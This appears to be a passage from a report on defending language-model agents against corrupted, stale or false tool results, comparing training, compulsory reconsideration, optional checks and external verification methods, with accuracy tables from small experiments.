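Training has not done better than prompting so far. Yang and colleagues trained three open models with several standard methods, some of which used examples of agents resisting false search results. The most consistent method, which rewards answers that resist a false result over answers that adopt it, lowered adoption by 1 to 5 points. Training on successful runs raised one model's adoption of false results by about 12 points.

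#### Compulsory and optional checks

Compulsory reconsideration gave the best result, although in a very small test. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 math problems and corrupted at most one tool return per run. In the compulsory condition, the program intercepted the model's first answer and prompted it to check its reasoning, tool use and result before submitting again. In two other conditions, the model could send a result to a fresh copy of itself for review, or use a tool that tested the result by a different method.

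| Accuracy with a corrupted return | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory reconsideration | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional test by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The optional checks hardly helped because the models rarely used them. They used the review in 7 of 54 runs and the other test in 19 of 55. Their final answer was correct in 25 of the 26 runs where they used a check. The checks might not work as well if they ran every time, since the models may have used them mainly when an error was already obvious.

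Compulsory reconsideration may well be less effective elsewhere. Each model had fewer than 30 corrupted runs per condition, and only Haiku's improvement over no check was statistically significant. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. In one, the model had to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3, and the tool's answer of 88/5 is obviously wrong because the result must be a whole number.

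The faults were also temporary. In 11 of the 55 runs with compulsory checks, the model got the correct value by repeating the call. If the fault had lasted and all 11 had failed, accuracy would have been 80%, about the same as with optional checks. That is the worst case, because some of the 11 might have found the answer another way. Repeated calls may also have helped in the runs with optional checks.

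Reconsidering did little harm in clean runs, where each model wrongly distrusted a correct return once in 31 problems and neither lost any accuracy. Forcing a second look therefore seems worthwhile for calculations that a model can redo. A model can't recompute an account balance, so it would reread the same number and have no new reason to doubt it.

### When the model has no answer of its own

The remaining checks use information from outside the model. Each one targets particular faults, so an operator has to choose checks based on how the tool is likely to fail. The pairings of faults and checks below are again inferences.

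| Check | Should catch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the returned record number with the requested one | Neighbouring record | Right number with another record's contents |
| Freshness stamp with an age limit | Stale price | A stamp that shows when the service replied |
| Unit stated in its own field | Kilogram–pound and thousandfold errors | A wrong label |
| Separate count of the full list | Dropped item | A count taken from the shortened list |
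| Repeat the same call | One-off faults of any kind | Lasting faults |
| Recompute from the original data | Wrong totals and conversions | Wrong original data |
| Second source | Most of the eight faults | Two sources that copy the same data |

A freshness stamp is the most direct defence against stale data, but it has to show when the value was true. In the exchange-rate example, a service that copied the rate at noon might stamp its reply 17:00, the time of the request, which would make the old rate look new. Any age limit also has to follow the publisher's schedule, since Friday's rate is still the latest one on Sunday.

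Code should enforce the freshness limit instead of leaving the model to interpret a freshness stamp. None of the tests described here used such stamps, but similar labels had little effect on models. When Yang and colleagues labelled false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told six models to consider the source, adoption of those results fell from 75.4% to between 71.1% and 72.4%. The rates for Reuters and Reddit differed by only 0.2 points.

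Recomputation helps when a tool has combined or converted data that the agent can still get. For example, an agent can add up eight invoices to check their total, or convert a euro price again to check the price in dollars. This catches arithmetic errors but not a missing invoice or a day-old euro price, because the new result would contain the same mistake.

A second source can also reveal those faults if it fails independently. If two services are each stale 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be stale in one request out of 10,000. If both copy the same feed at noon, they will be wrong together, so their agreement won't show that the value is right. The comparison also can't detect errors smaller than the normal difference between the sources. Two price services that usually differ by 0.5% can expose a 1% error but not a 0.3% error.

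When two sources disagree, the agent can't tell from that alone which is right, so it needs a third source, a reason to prefer one of them, or permission to leave the question open. In Dip and colleagues' tests, agents warned that a result was suspect still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time, because they tended to supply a number regardless. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%.
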